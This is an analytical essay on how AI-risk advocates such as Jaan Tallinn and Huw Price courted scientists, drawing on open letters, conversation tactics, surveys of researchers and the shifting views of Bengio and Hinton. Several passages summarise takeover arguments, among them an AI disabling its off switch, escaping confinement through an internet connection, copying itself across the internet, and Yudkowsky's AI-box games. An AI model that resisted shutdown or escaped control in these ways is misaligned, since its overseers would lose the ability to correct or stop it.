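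Price's own record is a bigger problem, because he went beyond saying that cold fusion deserved a look. In 2015 he wrote that fraud or a large error seemed increasingly unlikely in the case of Andrea Rossi, the engineer in his dinner bet. Rossi's backers later refused to pay him an $89 million success fee after a year-long trial, and by 2019 Price accepted there was evidence of dishonesty. Price had meanwhile made further bets, at long odds, that Rossi or another inventor, Robert Godes, would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In March 2019 he still thought it much more likely than not that Godes's company had what it claimed. A few months later, the three physicists judging the bets decided against Price on both men.

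In his 2022 paper he estimated at least an 80 per cent probability that Clean Planet was producing large amounts of unexplained heat. The Japanese business press had reported that the firm's boilers would be on sale in 2023. By January 2026 neither Clean Planet nor anyone else had released a working reactor.

A physicist who learned this about a founder of CSER might well trust CSER less. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) pointed out that Price was a philosopher rather than a physicist, and mentioned the Cambridge centre he directed. Two years later, a physicist on the committee for an anthology of Australian science writing vetoed Price's essay on the subject. Price took the veto as another illustration of the trap. It may have been, but the veto is equally consistent with the physicist being right about cold fusion.

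None of this affects the argument about costs, which doesn't require cold fusion to be real. Even the judges who ruled against Price were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved serious attention. But the episode suggests that someone who sets out to give a subject a fair hearing can easily end up believing more than the evidence supports. A professor who agreed to look at AI risk could have made the same mistake.

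People can also accept one of these claims and reject the other. Some of Price's critics on cold fusion had links to the rationalist community of Silicon Valley, to which Yudkowsky's writing is central, and the proceeds of the bets were to go to research on existential risk. In 2024 Price himself ranked four neglected ideas by how confident he was that they deserved attention, and put AI risk second and cold fusion last. The comparison probably harms his case with physicists, because many of them would associate AI risk with a subject they already despise.

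### From the advisory board to the extinction statement

By May 2014 CSER's advisory board included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Price and Rees had been recruiting academic advisers the year before, so one of them probably asked Hawking, who worked at their university. Tallinn may have had more to do with recruiting Tegmark, since both helped to found the Future of Life Institute that spring, and CSER described Tallinn as one of the institute's five founding members. Russell had been speaking publicly about the danger from AI since 2013 and presumably needed little persuading.

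These three advisers then wrote an article with Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, calling for more research on the risks of AI. In the version the Independent printed, Hawking, Russell and colleagues named four organisations: CSER, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn had co-founded two of them and given money to a third. Three of the article's four authors advised one of these organisations, and Tegmark also led another. Wilczek was less closely involved, but according to the Future of Life Institute (2014) he sat on a panel with Tallinn at its launch later that month. The notes on the authors introduced them by their posts, prizes and books, and a reader relying on those notes might have thought that four eminent people had reached the same view separately.

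The University of Cambridge (2014) and CSER both publicised the article as the work of three of the centre's advisers and Wilczek. It is less clear which of the four proposed writing it. Tegmark is perhaps the most likely, since he had an institute to launch. The Future of Life Institute's tribute, *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, described him as "a long-time collaborator", which fits that guess but doesn't confirm it.

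Russell then drafted an open letter in January 2015 and was the first to sign it, according to Quanta Magazine's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert*. An archived Wikipedia entry, *Future of Life Institute*, records that the institute circulated the letter at its conference in Puerto Rico and that Hawking and Musk signed afterwards. Musk was the 37th signatory. Thousands of others signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The argument now had the backing of a specialist, whom colleagues could not dismiss as a physicist writing outside his subject. Some people in machine learning still discounted Russell because they associated him with an older style of AI, so his endorsement helped only in parts of the field.

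The letter was easy to sign. Russell recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and wrote that these systems must do what people want them to do. A scientist who thought extinction by AI was absurd could have agreed with both points, so the signatures are weak evidence of who believed in the larger danger. They are even weaker evidence of who would change their research, for which the response to Musk's money is a better guide. By the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for a share of it, though some would no doubt have applied for any grant in the general area.

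By 2023 the organisers were using the names of earlier signatories to recruit new ones. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) describes two such approaches, both of which failed. In one, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, asked Richard Sutton to sign it too. Both men are Canadian pioneers of modern AI. Sutton refused outright. He had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark and found their scenarios implausible. He told Brownell that he looked for an argument and saw only people "using all the levers to generate fear".

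The other approach was an email that Tegmark sent in late May to Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter. Its subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Geoffrey Hinton is another pioneer of modern AI, and Amodei was by then running Anthropic. Tegmark attached a one-sentence statement that a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety had written for people to sign. It put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. He said it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate" about the most severe risks. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, later said that the institute had contacted some people in its network because the statement reflected a goal they shared.

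The subject line invited Brena to join respected signatories but gave him no reason to sign. That might have persuaded a scientist who already agreed but was afraid of looking foolish. Brena, however, considered the idea of AI wiping out humanity poorly founded in science, and thought the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after Covid. He had signed the pause letter because he was worried about job losses and companies taking people's data, not because he accepted the extinction argument. After some thought, he decided not to sign the new statement.

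The Center for AI Safety published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) on 30 May, naming Hinton and Bengio first, then the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge. He had been worried about extinction since before he entered the field, so he can hardly have got the idea from the famous signatories listed first.

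### How much the signatures prove

A sceptic could object that these endorsements are not independent evidence. If one person persuaded ten people to sign, a newspaper reader may mistake one expert opinion for ten.

Suppose a reader gives the argument a 20 per cent chance of being sound, which is odds of one to four. Suppose also that a scientist who studies it carefully will sign 60 per cent of the time if it is sound and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. Each signature that follows from careful study then doubles the odds that the argument is sound. How strongly ten signatures support the argument therefore depends on how many of the signers studied it carefully.

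| How the ten signatures came about | Change in the odds | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| All ten trust one persuader, who alone studied it | × 2 | 33% |
| Three studied it separately and seven followed them | × 8 | 67% |
| All ten studied it separately | × 1,024 | 99.6% |

The reader sees the same ten names in every case, and would be badly misled by treating the first as the last.

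The reply is that each signer could check the argument. The case for worrying about AI is public, so Russell or Bengio could go through it step by step, whereas nobody can go back and see what a witness to a crime saw. If ten mathematicians each work through a colleague's proof, their agreement is strong evidence that it is correct, even though they all heard of it from the same person. This is a good reply, because where a scientist first heard the argument matters much less than what they did afterwards. A chain of introductions doesn't by itself make the last signature worthless.

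But the reply holds only if the checking happened. Price once advised sceptical friends to watch colleagues who were closer to the action, and to consider moving when those colleagues moved, unless they knew something the colleagues didn't. He called scientists herd animals, like ostriches. His advice is sensible for one busy person, but if everybody follows it, many more people will sign than check. A persuader also chooses which version of an argument and which objections people hear, so ten honest checkers might all miss the same mistake.

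Refusals matter as well, but organisers have no reason to publish them, and the public knows about Sutton and Brena only because they talked to a journalist. Suppose the ten signers had all studied the argument separately, but 20 other scientists had also studied it and declined to sign. On the same assumptions, each refusal multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by four-sevenths, and the chance that it is sound falls below one per cent. That estimate is too low for the real case, since people refuse for many reasons, including fear for their reputation.

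The real chain was better than ten people trusting one persuader, because Russell and Krueger brought knowledge of AI that Tallinn could not have given them. Bengio has called a book by Russell a turning point, so the two were not wholly independent, but he was as well placed as anyone to find a flaw in it. Hawking and Wilczek could follow the logic but had no special knowledge of how AI was likely to develop. The 350 names of 2023 therefore represent several separate judgements, but probably far fewer than 350.

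The people who collected the signatures faced an awkward trade-off. While the subject was disreputable, signing was a risk for a scientist and therefore a sign of conviction. An invitation to join Hinton and Bengio removes most of that risk. It brings in scientists who had agreed all along but kept quiet, as Price hoped a counterweight would, but it also brings in people who have hardly thought about the matter, and outsiders can't easily tell the two groups apart.

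The subject could become respectable even if the eminent people who spoke up had not reached their views independently. A nervous researcher needed only to see that they had kept their standing. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group and had been worried since 2015, told Brownell that the open letters had played a huge role in changing the conversation, and that it was gratifying "to know that we weren't crazy".

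## What was said: questions, comparisons and the objections scientists raised

Tallinn's reputation could get him an hour of a professor's time, but he then had to explain the danger to someone who might never have thought about it. In his Edge essay he wrote that he sometimes began by asking people whether they had children and whether they could program computers.

### Two opening questions

Tallinn used the question about children to preempt people who respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive. He argued that a parent who says this is also saying that their own children don't deserve to survive, which they surely don't mean.

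This is a good answer to the remark, but it shows only that extinction would be terrible. Scientists who rejected the argument mostly thought that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and having children is no reason to change that estimate. The question may also have made an abstract subject feel personal, though Tallinn doesn't mention this. Price made a similar appeal in print, asking readers whether they would bet their grandchildren's lives on a machine being harmless just because it couldn't do philosophy.

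Tallinn used the question about programming to decide how to describe AI. To programmers, he could describe it as what it is, a computer program. Anyone who has written software knows that a program does what its code specifies, which is often not what its author intended, and this is a good part of the argument. With everyone else he had to use metaphors, which he called "necessarily imprecise".

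Tallinn distrusted metaphors. Following Elon Musk, he contrasted thinking by analogy, which is quick and easy, with reasoning from first principles, which is slow and painful but the only rigorous way to deal with something that has never happened. Nobody can design a rocket by imagining how they would behave if they were one. By this standard, a philosopher or biologist who met Tallinn heard the less reliable version of his case. Those who could follow the exact version were mostly computer scientists, who were also the best equipped to argue with it.

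Physicists were perhaps a middle case, since they are used to arguments from first principles even if they rarely program. Tallinn noticed that many of the people he supported were physicists, and he attributed this to the neutral way physics teaches people to see the world. Another reason may be that he had studied physics himself and went to physicists' conferences.

### Gorillas, seat belts and the environment

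Tallinn most often used a comparison with gorillas. Humans dominate the planet because they are intelligent, since many animals are faster or stronger. The gorillas' future now depends on what humans do, and people who build machines more intelligent than themselves could end up in the same position.

The comparison makes it easy to see how one species can lose control of its future to another that bears it no ill will. But gorillas didn't design humans, choose their goals or test them before releasing them. A sceptical engineer will say that this is a very large difference, and Tallinn can't answer that with the comparison alone. He needs the rest of his argument, in particular the claim that a capable system would have reason to disable its off switch. A listener who hears only about gorillas hears the conclusion but not this claim, which is the step experts most dispute.

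At the end of his New York Times essay, Price reported a comparison with seat belts, which addresses what to do about an improbable danger. Most people agree that wearing a seat belt makes sense, even though an accident is unlikely and the belt might not help, or might occasionally make things worse. Price added that many people don't bother in taxis, out of optimism or a worry about hurting the driver's feelings, and he thought that catastrophic risk had a similar image problem.

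The seat belt comparison is probably the best one for a scientist who thinks the danger is remote, because it supports a modest precaution without requiring agreement about the odds. It is weaker as evidence, because accident records show how often cars crash and how much seat belts help, but no such records exist for superintelligence. It also fits a research centre better than a halt to AI development, which would be more like giving up the car.

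In 2018 Tallinn was trying a third comparison, describing AI as an environmental risk. People can live only within a narrow range of conditions. They would die within minutes if the temperature changed by a hundred degrees, a tiny amount on an astronomical scale. A machine doesn't need those conditions, so it has no particular reason to preserve them. He liked this framing partly for diplomatic reasons, since everybody shares an environment, while social questions divide people. His example was a set of AI principles drawn up the year before, in which a clause on human rights might by itself have kept China from joining.

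This explains better than the gorilla comparison how people might die without anything trying to kill them. It still assumes a machine powerful enough to alter the planet, which sceptics doubt. The phrase "environmental risk" is also easier to misunderstand now, because many scientists would take it to mean the electricity and water that data centres use.

When people dismissed the subject as the work of cranks, Tallinn cited the Manhattan Project, an example well suited to physicists. Its scientists wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. Tallinn called it the first solid piece of research on existential risk and said he wanted more reports like it. The example is a fair reply, because nobody thinks less of those physicists for checking. However, they could do the calculation because they understood the physics,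 and a computer scientist could reasonably answer that nobody yet knows what to calculate for AI.

### The dinner at Jesus College

In 2018, a Popular Science journalist watched Tallinn at work over dinner in the hall of Jesus College, Cambridge. Tallinn was in town for a conference because he wanted academics to take AI safety seriously. The others at the table, also there for the conference, included a woman from Hong Kong who studied robotics and an older British man who had graduated from Cambridge in the 1960s. The man asked everybody where they had been to university, and Tallinn's answer, Tartu, did not impress him.

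The man then tried to turn the conversation to the news. Tallinn replied, "I am not interested in near-term risks," and moved on to superintelligence. He said advanced AI could dispose of people as quickly as people chop down trees, and that its relationship to us would be like ours to gorillas. The man objected that an AI would need a body to take physical control. Tallinn replied that he "could do a lot of damage" even if he were shut in a basement, as long as he had an internet connection.

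The reply answers the objection as the man put it. A person shut in a basement can still send messages, move money, hire people and break into computers, so they can have physical effects elsewhere without being there. The reply is also short and needs no technical vocabulary, which matters at a dinner.

But the man had asked about taking over, and doing a lot of damage falls well short of that. Somebody upstairs could also cut off the basement's electricity. Tallinn gave the journalist a better answer to this, suggesting that a superintelligent system confined by humans would be like an adult waking up in a prison built by blind five-year-olds. The journalist added that an AI might already have copied itself thousands of times across the internet. Either point would have been more useful at dinner than another animal metaphor.

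He could also have described the online chats Yudkowsky held starting in 2002, in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and another person played the gatekeeper. By his own account, Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five sessions. This is some evidence about persuasion through a screen, but it is weak because a volunteer in a game has much less to lose than a real gatekeeper.

Tallinn's comparisons may have prompted the man's objection. People fell trees with their hands and saws, and they came to dominate gorillas partly with weapons. Both comparisons involve creatures with bodies, so it was natural to ask where the machine's body was. A comparison to the Manhattan Project or a badly specified computer program would not have raised the question in the same way. The roboticist could probably have followed a more exact account, but Tallinn was speaking to a mixed table and relied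 on his metaphors.

Tallinn's remark about near-term risks didn't respond to anything the man had said, because the man only wanted to talk about the news and hadn't put forward a rival danger. Tallinn made it clear that he didn't care about the man's interests, shortly before raising his own and asking the man to care about them. A more patient advocate could have started from almost any story in that week's papers about a machine doing something its makers hadn't intended.

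He did better later in the visit, at a steakhouse with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Matthijs Maas, an AI policy researcher. When the conversation turned to whether AI might have rights, Tallinn said that consciousness was beside the point. Nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious, he said, but it would be very inconvenient to be in a room where the thermostat was set to minus 30 degrees. With this comparison, he could accept a doubter's premise that machines have no inner life and still show that they can be dangerous. His companions, though, already worked on the subject and didn't need convincing.

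### "Gateway drugs" and present harms

Tallinn used a more patient method with people who weren't ready to hear about superintelligence. He told Popular Science that CSER's other subjects, such as climate change and nuclear war, were "really just gateway drugs". Widely accepted threats would draw people in, and he hoped the horror of machines taking over the world would then persuade them to stay.

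This is fairly good psychology. A scientist who worries about nuclear war has already accepted that a technology could end civilisation and that serious people may study how. They then only have to decide whether AI is another such technology, which is easier than accepting everything at once. But the tactic depends on people coming to worry about AI too, and the Cambridge examples are not encouraging. Rees came to the project worried about biology and climate, and those largely remained his concerns. The zoologist who told Price that he feared designer bacteria still thought the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. It is also unclear whether the tactic is candid towards the people it draws in.

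Some people who cared about AI safety disagreed with Tallinn about which dangers should come first. Critics complained that worrying about rogue machines distracted from more pressing problems, such as algorithms built mostly by white men or trained on data biased towards them. Terah Lyons ran the Partnership on AI, whose members included several institutes that Tallinn funded. She warned that neglecting such problems now might lead people to build a world they didn't want to live in. She also thought that some of these problems, including bias, were early versions of ones that superintelligent AI might raise.

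Tallinn replied that superintelligent AI brings threats of its own. Elsewhere that year he said he expected a stark change once systems could develop their own technology. He thought some of the work on today's problems might carry over, but that this wasn't obvious.

That is a reasonable answer to Lyons's second point but doesn't answer her first. If attention is scarce, a danger's uniqueness doesn't show that it deserves attention before harms that are already happening. Tallinn had a better reply in his Edge essay, where he explained that he looked for neglected problems because he could make little difference to inequality or global warming. This justifies his own choice of what to fund, but it is less persuasive to a professor who has spent a decade on biased algorithms and whose skills are useful there.

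Lyons had also given him an opening. Researchers who study bias work on systems that learned something their designers didn't want, and an advocate could start from that problem and move on to discussing more capable systems without asking the researcher to give up anything.

### What one advocate learned from talking to academics

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen in Germany, tried something close to that approach. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, some of them long talks and others brief exchanges beside a poster. Most were with PhD students and only a handful with professors.

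Most people were more open than he had expected, but many had different worries. They could easily imagine a government using AI for surveillance but struggled to imagine a system causing harm nobody intended, because they thought of AI as a tool that would do what people wanted. Some assumed that AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars.

When Hobbhahn began with extinction, people took him less seriously. They suspected him of seeking attention, or of using an enormous imagined loss to make up for a tiny probability. He sympathised, since he reacts the same way when somebody tells him that fertiliser will end civilisation and he can't see how. So he began with technical problems, such as why nobody can tell how a neural network arrives at a given answer. He might point out how good the language model GPT-3 was, ask what a similar system could do in ten years, and then ask what would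 happen if people couldn't control it. Many conversations still reached extinction, but typically after half an hour.

He also stopped trying to convert people. He thought they would resist if they felt a stranger was selling them something, but could draw their own conclusions if they heard why others were worried. He sent papers because academics tended to ignore blog posts. When people asked how they could help, he looked for a topic near their own. For example, he suggested that someone who trained systems with rewards study how to design the rewards.

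Even so, people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to redescribe their existing research as safety work, which Hobbhahn admitted he had once done too. They knew that changing subject could mean losing publications and perhaps a career. He knew of people who had entered the field because of him, but he gave no number.

Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though they varied a great deal. He suggested that their status depended on the research they already did, that they had less reason to defer to a student, and that they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. Tallinn's standing would have helped with the second problem, but hardly with the others. Replying to a reader, Hobbhahn added that the people who took safety seriously were mostly those who expected AI to transform the world soon. If he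 is right, how soon a professor expects that to happen may matter more than how well the advocate argues.

In a later review of the post, he wrote that people had become much more receptive. More people than he had expected were spreading the message or changing what they did, though probably still fewer than one in ten. By then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so the figure is weak evidence about professors.

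These are one man's impressions of his own conversations, and his listeners may have been polite. Another academic, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, told him that his observations seemed right but that the best approach also depended on the listener's politics. In this academic's experience, colleagues on the left responded more to bias and unemployment, libertarians responded more to censorship, and conservatives were surprisingly open to arguments about extinction. This suggests that no single rule about what to say first would suit every listener.

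### Which readings researchers liked

Two advocates tested some of these impressions on a small scale. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave about 28 researchers eight introductory readings and talks. They chose the researchers at random from people with papers at the leading machine learning conferences of 2021. All the researchers went through the material in the same order and rated each item from one to seven for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

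The researchers preferred technical material written by their peers. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ranked first. An essay by Ajeya Cotra ranked near the bottom, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", ranked last. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked for a large funder of AI safety, and people already in the movement thought highly of their work. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and they asked for empirical evidence.

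Readers of the study found a serious problem with taking these results as support for Hobbhahn. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction. Few in the field would dispute his main point, that AI systems can change in kind as they grow larger. An article unrelated to AI risk could have received the best ratings. The ratings measure what researchers enjoyed and agreed with, but Gates and Burns did not ask them what changed their minds, which is what an advocate wants to know.

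Gates's own talk ranked about second even though it is about alignment and the danger from AI throughout, which suggests that frankness need not put researchers off. The talk describes what AI researchers had told Gates in interviews, so the audience heard their colleagues' objections at length. The participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, which may have biased them in the talk's favour, although they seemed willing to criticise it.

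The ratings may also reflect the authors' standing. One reader suggested testing this by putting the names of admired researchers on the unpopular essays to see whether their ratings rose. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to run the test. Fame was evidently not the only factor, since an essay by Stuart Russell, surely among the best known of the eight, only tied for fourth place.

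### Whether reading an argument changed anyone's mind

Tallinn had drawn on Russell's essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, for the point about competence and malice. Severin Field later used an excerpt from the essay in a survey that did measure opinions before and after. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, but many were early in their careers, and the typical academic had around five years' experience in machine learning.

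Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale. Each then read one of four short pieces, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the pieces were Russell's excerpt, an older warning about technology by the programmer Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a magazine article on preventing misuse of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a comparison.

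Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, which again shows that people can approve of an argument without changing their view. Some raised objections to the readings that Tallinn would have recognised. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained about forecasts that simply extend a line on a graph.

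The survey was too small to show which reading worked best. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each piece. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.7 points for the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which is a lot to expect from five minutes' reading. The 65 or so people who read one of the three warnings are a better test of whether warnings work at all. On the same assumption, an average shift of about 0.3 points among them would probably have shown up. The three pieces together therefore probably didn't have a large effect, though a smaller one is quite possible. A conversation in which people can raise objections might do better.

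Field thought much of the scepticism came from unfamiliarity. Before they read anything, 77 per cent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Tallinn's argument about the off switch is an example. People who knew the safety literature were less likely to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought so, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

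The correlation does not show that ignorance causes the doubt. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field's sample also included about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where he did the work, who were bound to be both well informed and concerned. His experiment also counts somewhat against his explanation, since giving people an argument to read barely changed their views. Still, the figures could be useful to an advocate. Many of the researchers had never properly encountered the argument about off switches, which answers the obvious objection to Tallinn's basement.

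### What AI researchers worry about most

A professor who accepts that catastrophic risks deserve concern may still be much more worried about something else. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers around the world an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named hype. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

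Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, also published the 3 per cent figure, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Karanam, one of the team. The article used the same 3,718 answers and the same table, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, cautioned that the figure was incomplete because a larger group had worried about alignment or control.

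That group was 4.0 per cent of the total. Adding the people who mentioned advanced AI or human disempowerment brings the share with a worry at all similar to Tallinn's to at most 10.4 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because the team could count one answer under as many as three headings. Even at 10.4 per cent, about nine in ten researchers had a different main worry, which agrees with what Hobbhahn heard from doctoral students.

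A survey question that asks for one main worry understates respondents' other worries. O'Donovan and colleagues criticised an earlier survey by Katja Grace and colleagues for the opposite fault, because it asked researchers for the probability of human extinction and did not let them describe the risks in their own way. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the 2,778 researchers in that survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The same researcher could easily give that answer in Grace's survey and name "misinformation" as the main worry in O'Donovan's.

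The British team also collected its answers in June and July 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Almost four in ten wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down.

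| Who asked, and when | What they asked researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | How likely is extinction or something as bad? | 37.8–51.4% gave at least a 10% chance |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | What one thing worries you most? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
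| Cybernews, 2026 | Is self-improving AI plausibly a major risk within five years? | 63.7% thought it very or somewhat plausible |

The questions in the table differ too much to show a trend, and the Cybernews sample is small. But most researchers no longer seem to find the idea of an intelligence explosion absurd. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a set of 25 interviews published in March 2026, reports similar views. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, and most thought that automating AI research carried serious risks. Nine of the 25 were academics and eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, so the group was closer to the technology than a typical faculty.

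Most of the researchers in the Cybernews poll nevertheless thought the main dangers were what people would do with AI and how it would affect society. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had similar priorities when asked to choose the three kinds of risk that most concerned them up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8 per cent, ahead of the centralisation of power, while 21.6 per cent chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves. An advocate who told someone with these priorities that near-term risks were of no interest, as Tallinn told the guest at Jesus College, would be dismissing the dangers that worried them most.

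## Why years of conversation did not move some scientists, and what did

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have each described in some detail how they came to their views on advanced AI, which a survey taken at one moment can't show. Bengio and Hinton heard the case for worrying about it years before they acted, and both changed course in early 2023. Russell had changed course about ten years earlier.

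### Bengio and his student

David Krueger began his master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013 under Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) recalled that before the advances of 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. Hinton's online lectures drew him into the field and alarmed him about ten years before Hinton became alarmed. Krueger told the Canadian inquiry that the lectures made him realise human-level AI might be only a few decades away.

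Krueger says he kept fairly quiet at first. Over drinks, a fellow student asked what people thought would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said he expected it to consume the Earth, and the others looked at him as if he were mad.

Krueger's argument with Bengio began in earnest after Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Krueger remembers Bengio saying that the people raising the alarm had read too much science fiction. Bengio played down the danger on Radio-Canada, then sent the interview to his research group's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first open letter. Krueger replied that he mostly agreed with the alarmists. The thread drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger complained that the research agenda published with the letter lacked urgency, and pointed to its passage on why a system pursuing a goal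 would avoid being switched off. In person, he recalls, Bengio objected that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks size is enough, but it doesn't address the argument about goals.

Krueger says Bengio soon came to regard the concern as valid and was glad that a few people were thinking about it, but thought there were more pressing problems. So the arguments of those years had some effect on what Bengio believed, though it is impossible to say whether the change was due to Krueger, Bostrom or the general publicity.

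Bengio remembers being less engaged. In a podcast interview recorded in autumn 2023, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he said he first came across the idea only about a decade earlier, roughly when Krueger arrived. He knew his student was very concerned, but "didn't really pay too much attention". The eleven emails and the radio interview suggest he paid more attention than that. Both accounts could be true if Bengio thought about the question for a few weeks, answered it to his own satisfaction and put it aside.

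It is also unclear how often Krueger pressed Bengio afterwards. Krueger did his doctorate at Bengio's institute, but under Aaron Courville. He says he has talked about the risk at every chance for over a decade, yet most of the exchanges with Bengio that he describes come from one short period. The two may have been at the same institute for years without regularly discussing the risk.

### Russell's book and ChatGPT

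In 2019 Bengio read and evaluated Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he understood Russell's arguments about machines with the wrong goals only intellectually. He still believed that AI research was on a good course and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

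His reasons were coherent. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger came. He also supposed that such distant machines would work quite differently from current ones, so it was difficult to design safety mechanisms for them. That last reason matters because it turned a belief about timing into a reason not to do the research. If he had been right about the date, leaving the problem to later researchers would have been fairly sensible.

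When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but over the next month or two he grew more and more impressed. GPT-4, which followed, was clearly better at the kind of reasoning he had been working on, although its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. This was evidence against the argument in his own papers that such systems lacked certain ingredients. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply what was still missing, which suggested that human-level AI was close. He now expected it in five to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He agreed with a podcast interviewer that his earlier range had been 20 to 100 years.

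That spring, Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause. He mentions his wider reading about AI safety only after that, and says it led him to conclude that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If his account is in order, he signed before he had studied most of the literature, although he had gone through Russell's version of the argument four years earlier.

### The cost of doubting one's life's work

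At the end of May 2023, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied saying this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around bringing something useful to humanity.

He explains why in his essay. To accept the argument, he had to ask whether his own work was doing good. Most people want to believe they are contributing something worthwhile, and it is painful to suspect the opposite, so they push the thought away or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He wrote that he thought a great deal about his 20-month-old grandson, and that on some days he wished he could still brush the danger aside. He told the podcast that, like many people, he hadn't wanted to look in uncomfortable places.

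Bengio's account is believable, partly because it doesn't flatter him, but it can't explain why he changed his mind when he did. His career and identity were also at stake in 2015 and 2019, and by 2023 he probably had more to lose by doubting the work, since it seemed much closer to succeeding. Identity more likely explains why weak objections satisfied him for so long. His account also doesn't show which side is right, because advocates have careers and identities too. Bengio concedes this and expects that biases still affect his thinking.

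### Hinton and Bostrom at the Royal Society

Hinton's early views were closer than Bengio's to those of the advocates. Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker article *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London, where Bostrom spoke. When an audience member suggested that nobody could contain a highly adaptive AI, Bostrom grew a little frustrated. He said people tended to think either that control was hopeless or that it was so easy that it would take care of itself, and that both views implied no one needed to make an effort now.

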